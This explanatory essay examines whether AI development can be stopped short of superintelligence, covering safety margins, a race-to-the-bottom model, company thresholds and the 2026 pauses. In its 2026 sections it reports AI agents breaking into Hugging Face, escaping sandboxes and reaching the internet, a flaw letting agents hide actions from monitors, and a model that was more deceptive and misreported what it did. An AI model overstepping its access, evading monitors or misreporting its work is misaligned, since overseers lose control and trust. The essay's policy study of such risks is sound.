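# Can AI development be stopped at a fixed point short of superintelligence?

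## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that openly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt development before superintelligence arrives. A halt needs a stopping point, meaning a chosen level of AI capability or computing that nobody may exceed.

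These people fear that, at some level of capability, humans will lose control of the systems they have built, or a few humans will use them to do enormous harm. The edge of risk is the most capable AI that developers can build before catastrophe becomes likely. Nobody knows exactly where it lies. Can humanity choose where to stop AI development, or will it stop only at the edge of risk, if it stops at all?

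Pessimists point to competition. Each gain in capability earns a company money and may give a state some military advantage, and everyone fears that a rival will take the step they decline. Pessimists therefore expect the will to stop to appear only once the danger is plain, when it is imminent or already here. In *When To Stop AI*, written after the leadership fight at OpenAI in late 2023, Nathan Gardels judged that commercial incentives had for the moment prevailed over precaution, and he expected rivalry among companies and nations to speed up development. Optimists answer that governments have rejected technologies that laboratories could have pursued, such as human cloning, and that the industrial facilities AI depends on are too big to hide. Others think an early stop is possible but unwise, because each year of delay withholds medical and economic gains from people alive now.

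### Three separate questions

Arguments about stopping AI development often conflate three questions: where the limit should be, whether the parties would agree to it, and whether it would hold once they did.

Where to draw the line depends on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that because the critical thresholds are unknown, preventing superintelligence amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely. Better knowledge might not settle where the line should go, either. Several of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more exactly someone defines a red line, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches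 the danger it is meant to mark. One former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Participants also worried that a line drawn too early would hinder useful work.

The decision to halt AI development is political, and Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, separate it from the ability to halt. They call the ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring and restricting AI work, and they think people who disagree about ever using it should still want it to exist. The parties are already split on slowing down. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind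 and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A slowdown also differs from a stop, because AI keeps advancing. Under the plan that Axios described in *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

A limit that works in its first year also has to survive better methods, changes of government and covert projects, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says that humanity could in theory stay at roughly its present level forever. But it says this would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and it advises treating monitoring as temporary.

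A line set far below the edge leaves room for mistakes, but fewer parties will sign because they have to give up more. More would sign if the line were close to the edge, but then a single violation or measurement error might be enough to cross the edge. Even if every state signed and obeyed the treaty, the line could still be in the wrong place.

### How developers train and run a frontier model

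A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for them. The developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts the next token. Software compares the prediction with the real text, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. This happens over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters again to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

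Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who holds it can copy. Running the finished model is called inference. A user sends a request, and the model produces its answer one token at a time without changing the weights. The distinction between training and inference matters for any limit, because a ban on large training runs blocks new models but still allows people to run existing ones.

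Both activities consume arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. The total that goes into training a model measures the size of the training run. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Take an imaginary model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

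6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A leading AI chip of 2023 sustained about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The training run would take one such chip about 9,500 years, and would take 100,000 of them five weeks. Inference takes far less compute per use. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one chip could perform in five seconds if the model fit on it.

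Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly during training, and distance slows the exchange, so developers pack them into a few large data centres with fast cabling, heavy cooling and large power supplies. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that people once thought AI impossible to regulate because anybody could build it on a laptop in a garage. Because building it now costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and takes such specialised hardware, he called the hardware the main point for international regulation.

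That argument covers only part of what drives progress. *If Anyone Builds It* lists better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. Inspectors can count chips and find data centres, but an algorithm is an idea that someone can remember and take elsewhere.

### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do further research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Wen (2026), in the technical literature survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, uses a stricter test than newspapers usually do, requiring each gain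 to strengthen the system's capacity to produce the next one. Wen finds studies that meet this test in limited settings, but none that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

AI is speeding up AI research and development inside the companies, but it is hard to say by how much. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data for eleven weeks. According to figures quoted by The Indian Express, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range for the true speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes around 80% of the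 acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

These numbers warrant caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Salvaggio points out that all this appeared as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

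OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write inference code. Researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

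OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 as the company's new frontier model. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical". No earlier model that OpenAI released to the public had reached "High". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits OpenAI for admitting it. For now, then, humans still direct AI research and AI speeds it up. This falls short of the intelligence explosion Good described, but it already matters for anyone planning to stop in time.

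### The safety margin

The safety margin is the distance between a stopping point and the best estimate of the edge of risk. Suppose researchers believe the edge lies between 50 and 150 on some scale of capability, with every point equally likely, so their best estimate is 100. A government that sets its limit at 100 has a 50% chance of permitting AI beyond the edge, because the edge is as likely to be below 100 as above it. For any limit L in the range, the chance of overshooting is (L − 50) / 100. Lowering the limit to 60 gives a safety margin of 40 and cuts the chance to 10%.

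Keeping the margin can mean giving up safe capability. If the true edge is 150, a world that stopped at 60 has forgone 90 points of safe capability. Averaged over the whole range, the limit of 60 forgoes 40.5 points and the limit of 100 forgoes 12.5. Greater uncertainty about the edge increases the loss. If the range ran from 0 to 200, the same one-in-ten chance would require a limit of 20.

Faster progress also leaves less margin. If models gain two points a month and the parties need six months to notice a violation and respond, the margin shrinks by 12 points before they act. If AI-led research doubles the pace, it shrinks by 24.

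*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, argues for conservative limits because the field cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that safety research is slow and that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next will not be fatal.

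### Lines that everybody can see

A well-placed limit is of little use if the parties cannot settle on it. In The Strategy of Conflict (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, which has no special merit as a meeting place except that each person expects the other to think of it. Such a choice became known as a focal point. In bargaining over limits, a focal point is a line that parties settle on because each expects the others to notice it. Zero and round numbers are good candidates. Schelling thought enemies at war could more easily settle on "no gas" than "some gas", which raises questions about how much and where.

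A conspicuous line, such as a round number of FLOP, could lie well past the point of danger. Lines that follow the danger more closely can be hard to apply because it is hard to tell when they have been crossed, as Anthropic has already found. One threshold in its safety policy is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is the plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured from a slightly different baseline, includes two. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own account of where it stands, in a statement carried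 by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### The proposed stopping points

AI companies have written danger thresholds into their own policies, and a model that reaches one can trigger a pause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) links this practice to commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul. Some campaigners want to stop now, at today's capabilities. A compute cap would set a legal limit on the FLOP used to train a model, or on the computing power that one site may run. Another proposal would let chips run only programs on an approved list (an allowlist), each with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets a written specification (formal verification). *Keep the Future Human* describes the cryptography that could bind a chip to its software. Others would let development continue until AI matches top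 human experts and pause it there. The last proposal, which *Architects of our own demise* puts most bluntly, is to collect and destroy AI hardware and dismantle the chip supply chain.

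## Stopping at the edge of risk: company thresholds and the pauses of 2026

The leading AI companies already have a rule for when to stop. They keep building, but test each new model for a short list of dangerous abilities. If a model shows one, they add safeguards or hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

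Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement among the areas OpenAI has to test before deploying a model. The company's cybersecurity thresholds refer to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model counts as "High" if it can develop working zero-day attacks that can be carried out remotely on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at the next level, "Critical", can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user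 gives it only the goal.

A rule of this kind puts the stop near the edge of risk by design, because the threshold describes a danger that testers can find only in a model that already has it. By then the company has trained the model, its staff may be using it, and somebody could steal its weights. Companies do leave some room. OpenAI acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level, without waiting for proof, but nobody can say how much safety margin that adds. The threshold is also not a strict stopping point, since the company may go past it once it judges its own safeguards good enough.

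The argument for stopping this late is that a company that waits for an alarming test result gives up very little capability it could have developed safely, and can show the result to staff, investors and customers when it asks them to accept a delay. If it stopped earlier, it could show them only a forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that researchers cannot learn much from models that are too weak to misbehave. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could barely act in the world, and he compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. People who want an immediate pause answer that nobody will recognise the last safe moment when it comes.

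An incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness in the thresholds. During a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. Astra, which later became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part, so the attack came from models that the thresholds permitted. The thresholds measure how much damage a model could do if someone directed it at a target, but nobody had directed these agents at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable and no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

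### What competition does to caution

A company can keep to its threshold only as long as it can tolerate its rivals continuing development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this competitive pressure.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses only its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

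Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the maximum ability, µ, is large, ability mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a mediocre team can take the lead by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at total safety. If one of them trims s from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 1 to it and losing is worth 0, so it gains roughly 0.01. The price is an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that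 it would have won anyway, which comes to 0.005. So it trims. The other team does the same sum, and both go on trimming until a further cut costs as much as it gains:

0.01 × s × e = 0.01 × ½, so with e = 1, s = 0.5

For n teams, the safety level is s = µ / (e × n), capped at 1, which is total safety.

The two teams end up equally reckless, so each still wins half the time. But the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team's expected value from the race has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

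The risk of disaster rises when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, picks a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this case, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by ∆ and sets its safety at s. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety ∆ lower, which makes winning worth s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − ∆, so the leader can set its safety no higher than s = ∆/e without being overtaken. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

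With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger unless each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, extra teams slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a large field is unlikely to consist only of weak teams. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

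The model has one race with one finish, and it leaves out governments, customers who care about safety, and any small accident that might frighten everybody first. Still, it predicts that the leader will be about as careful as its lead allows, and anyone can compare that prediction with what companies do.

### What stopped in 2026, and what started again

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pledged to pause development if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to a Semafor report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

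The Hugging Face attack then gave OpenAI a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

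OpenAI let work resume piece by piece as each project met new security rules. Automatic monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, and a rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing for other work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) records that the big run restarted on 28 August.

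On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused those internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a single web file. It had also chained together several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

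Two days later OpenAI began to release it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so that they could fix their security weaknesses. OpenAI limited the advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders later. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI also uses filters and account checks.

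The release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI can fairly argue that the framework exists to make a dangerous model safe to release, and that defenders need such tools before attackers build their own. But then even the framework's top level only holds a model back until OpenAI decides to release it.

The August repairs soon proved inadequate. On 20 September, 23 days after the big run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The exercise also exposed a flaw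 in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI set the conditions for that restart and judged for itself whether it had met them. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

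During the same pause OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting back to users. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, in the Free Press Journal, adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so better behaviour in one model had not carried over to the next. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 had been due.

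In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic's next pause did not follow an incident, by Amodei's account. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller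 research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. The delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with the security work by January.

Passing a capability threshold stopped very little by itself in 2026. Astra's possible Critical rating contributed to the summer slowdown, but the attack on Hugging Face had come first. An escape caused the September pause, and bad behaviour in tests sank GPT-6.1. This fits the pessimists' expectation that companies stop only when danger is obvious. It also shows that a fairly small scare can be enough, which the pessimists tend to leave out. Nobody had died, and Amodei himself estimated that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage.

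The race model explains the length of the stops well. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The stops lasted two weeks, eleven days and six weeks, all shorter than such a gap. The model is worse at explaining why Anthropic delayed at all. Anthropic held back days after first selling shares to the public, even though Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the stock that day and an index provider added it, so the rise is poor evidence that investors like caution, but they did not punish the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had set it back competitively.

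### Offers to slow down together

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could slow down at any time. The companies would much rather do it together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request is close to Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, which would make a halt possible without committing anyone to one.

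Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other companies and governments. Amodei said explicitly that he wanted to slow development, not halt it, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay.

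On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment, and none can be sure that the others will follow if it slows down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

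By November Amodei wanted Congress to let regulators block training runs and releases. His outline would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. If a company finishes a new frontier model every four months, 14 days is about 12% of that cycle, and 60 to 90 days is between half and three quarters of it. Older models could still help during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. But if AI sped the cycle up to one month, a 60-day wait would outlast it, and no model could help to build its immediate successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and on these numbers the comparison holds up, because a fixed wait restrains development more as the cycle gets shorter.

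Amodei gives no figures for the point at which regulators should block a model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and would let a qualified agency set the values. He also describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a rival proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit in steps as safety methods improve. Before each step, a company would have to prove that its safeguards work, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score. UA.News' Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*,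 reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

So Altman and Brockman's ceiling could move. Amodei's capability thresholds would not be a permanent stopping point either, because regulators would block a model above a threshold only if its safety had not improved to match. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

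The race model suggests that both plans could make companies less safe. Published scores would let every company see how close its rivals are, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's strength, including its own. But companies can test each other's released models, so total ignorance is hardly possible. If each team already knows its own strength, learning its rivals' strength can reduce the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. More importantly, teams in the model have no way to promise each other a level of safety, whereas evaluators inside every company could make such a promise checkable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, and they warn that secrecy makes these harder to reach.

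Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead, and that the others then race too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the regulator is the weak point, because Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch.

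A sincere deal between the companies might also be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A statute would settle the matter, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has dismissed Amodei's version as "regulatory capture", a set of fixed costs that only large laboratories can absorb.

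## Stopping now or waiting for the last safe moment

Neither Amodei's plan nor OpenAI's would stop AI development today. Some researchers and campaigners want a pause (a halt that can be lifted later) now, at existing capabilities. Others want to pause later, when AI is much closer to the point where further development would be unsafe.

The researcher Katja Grace often hears people say they support pausing AI at some point, but not yet. In a short 2026 post, she set out their usual reasons and answered them.

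### Reasons to wait, and Grace's answers

Some people want to wait because a later pause would give researchers better AI models to work with. Researchers would use the pause to try to work out how to keep powerful AI under control, and the best models available could do some of that work. Grace answers that nobody can stop at the exact moment they choose, because stopping takes time and development continues meanwhile.

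The time needed to stop AI development depends on who is stopping it. One reader of Grace's post thought that Washington could get about 80% of the effect by ordering the big American laboratories to stop and settling the details later. Others noted that the US government had recently moved quickly to restrict some new models, though blocking a release is easier than stopping research. Another reader described a slower course, in which governments build support, work out how to track chips, negotiate, fail, negotiate again and agree on a pause that starts two years later. A quick stop is plausible if one frightened country acts alone, but the slower course is plausible for a treaty. On the illustrative scale used earlier, where models gain two points a month, a two-year delay would add 48 points, which is more than the cautious government's safety margin of 40. Even people who want a late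 pause therefore have reason to start negotiating well before they want it to begin.

Another argument for waiting is that governments can draw on political support for a pause only once. If that support is enough for only a few months, the pause should come when those months matter most. Grace thinks instead that a first pause would make a second easier. Many people withhold their support because they believe a pause is impossible, and an actual pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave in place working systems for carrying out another.

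Some readers doubted that practice would help, citing Covid. Governments got plenty of practice in 2020, but one reader questioned whether the world is now better prepared for a pandemic, since opponents of the measures have had years to organise. Others replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while a halt to AI research would barely affect most people. They also cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced vaccines quickly, as a model for next time. The sceptic concluded that practice helps if people later judge the measure to have been fair, effective and worthwhile. An AI pause might not meet that standard, because nobody could show that it had prevented a catastrophe. Inspectors and records of who owns which chips would still be useful, even if voters had turned against the policy.

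An early pause that looked needless might also discredit the next one, especially if it hurt the economy. Grace expects the opposite. She thinks the public largely dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change AI's course. One reader pointed out that AI apps have topped the download charts for years. That doesn't refute Grace, since people can use a product and still want the government to restrain its makers. But her reply rests on a guess about the public mood, and it is her weakest. Another reader put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one more likely, and warned that a pause by one country could easily backfire if it let China catch up.

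Many people think that present models are not dangerous enough to justify a halt. Grace replies that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that they are improving very fast. If governments wait until they are confident of the danger, they will start much too late. The attack on Hugging Face, which came soon after she wrote, supports her point that danger is hard to measure, because the models responsible were within OpenAI's thresholds. It also slightly supports the other side, because OpenAI had time to react. But it weakens Amodei's argument about weak models, at least as it applies to a pause now, because agents that break out of their test environments give safety researchers plenty to study.

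### Which pause, and by whom?

Several readers complained that "pause now" does not specify a policy. It could mean a ban on training runs above some number of FLOP, a moratorium on data centres in one country, or a rule that no new model may beat the current best score on a programming test. A pause passed by a legislature might exempt the intelligence agencies. Readers also asked what would end a pause. One thought a pause had no chance without a list of conditions for each step, and another feared that a regulator whose only job was to prevent harm would never let development resume.

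A defender of Grace's post took her to be asking people who already want some kind of pause later whether they have a good reason not to have the same pause now. On that reading, it is fair to leave the pause vague because the later one is usually just as undefined, but a government would still have no specific policy to enact.

Some of the disagreement depends on who is pausing. A company with a three-month lead that pauses alone can stop for three months before competitors catch up, whether it stops now or later. The pause would probably be more useful later, when the models are more dangerous and more helpful for research. Under an international pause that works, nobody is catching up, so nobody has to save limited pause time for later. The worry that support for a pause can be used only once therefore applies mainly to a pause by one company or country, while Grace's replies work best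 for an international one.

In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He saw a risk of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and he thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare for it. But he was less sure that a "partial pause" would be good.

### Whether stopping gets harder

Grace's opponents assume that a pause will still be possible when they want it. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that it will be harder by then. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby fiercely against stopping just short of the next model. It would also change the economy so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer fit.

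Dickens also argues that an AI research assistant that can speed up safety research can speed up capabilities research too, and will probably be better at capabilities research. Progress in capabilities is easy to measure, and AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results. Recent models, for example, have improved more in mathematics and coding than in writing or philosophy.

During a well-enforced pause, law-abiding laboratories would not use their AI for capabilities research, so this imbalance would mostly benefit cheats. Dickens imagines one person in a garage using the latest model to do work that used to take a team of PhDs. Inspectors would struggle to find that person. How dangerous such a person would be depends on whether better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

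Some people hope that a responsible company will stay ahead and then use its lead to work on safety at the last minute, but Dickens doubts that its leaders would judge the moment well. Pausing would certainly cost them profits, and a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway. They would also have every reason to persuade themselves that a catastrophe was unlikely if they continued, since it would be only a possibility.

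As a counterpoint, he notes that the public already dislikes AI, and he hopes that if it starts to take people's jobs, the anger will create enough political will to outweigh the money. But companies would probably start making that money before the political will formed. A company can sell a model as soon as it can do a job, while employers need time to reorganise and lay people off, and their former workers need more time to persuade a legislature to act. If AI is speeding up its own development by then, the delay could be dangerous. People who have lost their jobs may also ask for an income or a ban on replacing workers, neither of which would stop a laboratory from training its next model.

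In a footnote, Dickens concedes that a pause "as soon as possible" may not come until AI has already reached human level, because governments first need the support and rules to impose it. Any plan to pause in the 2030s at the level of top human experts faces the same difficulty.

### What waiting costs people alive today

All these arguments concern when a pause would do the most good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made him one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, has since considered what people would lose by delaying. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent many of these deaths.

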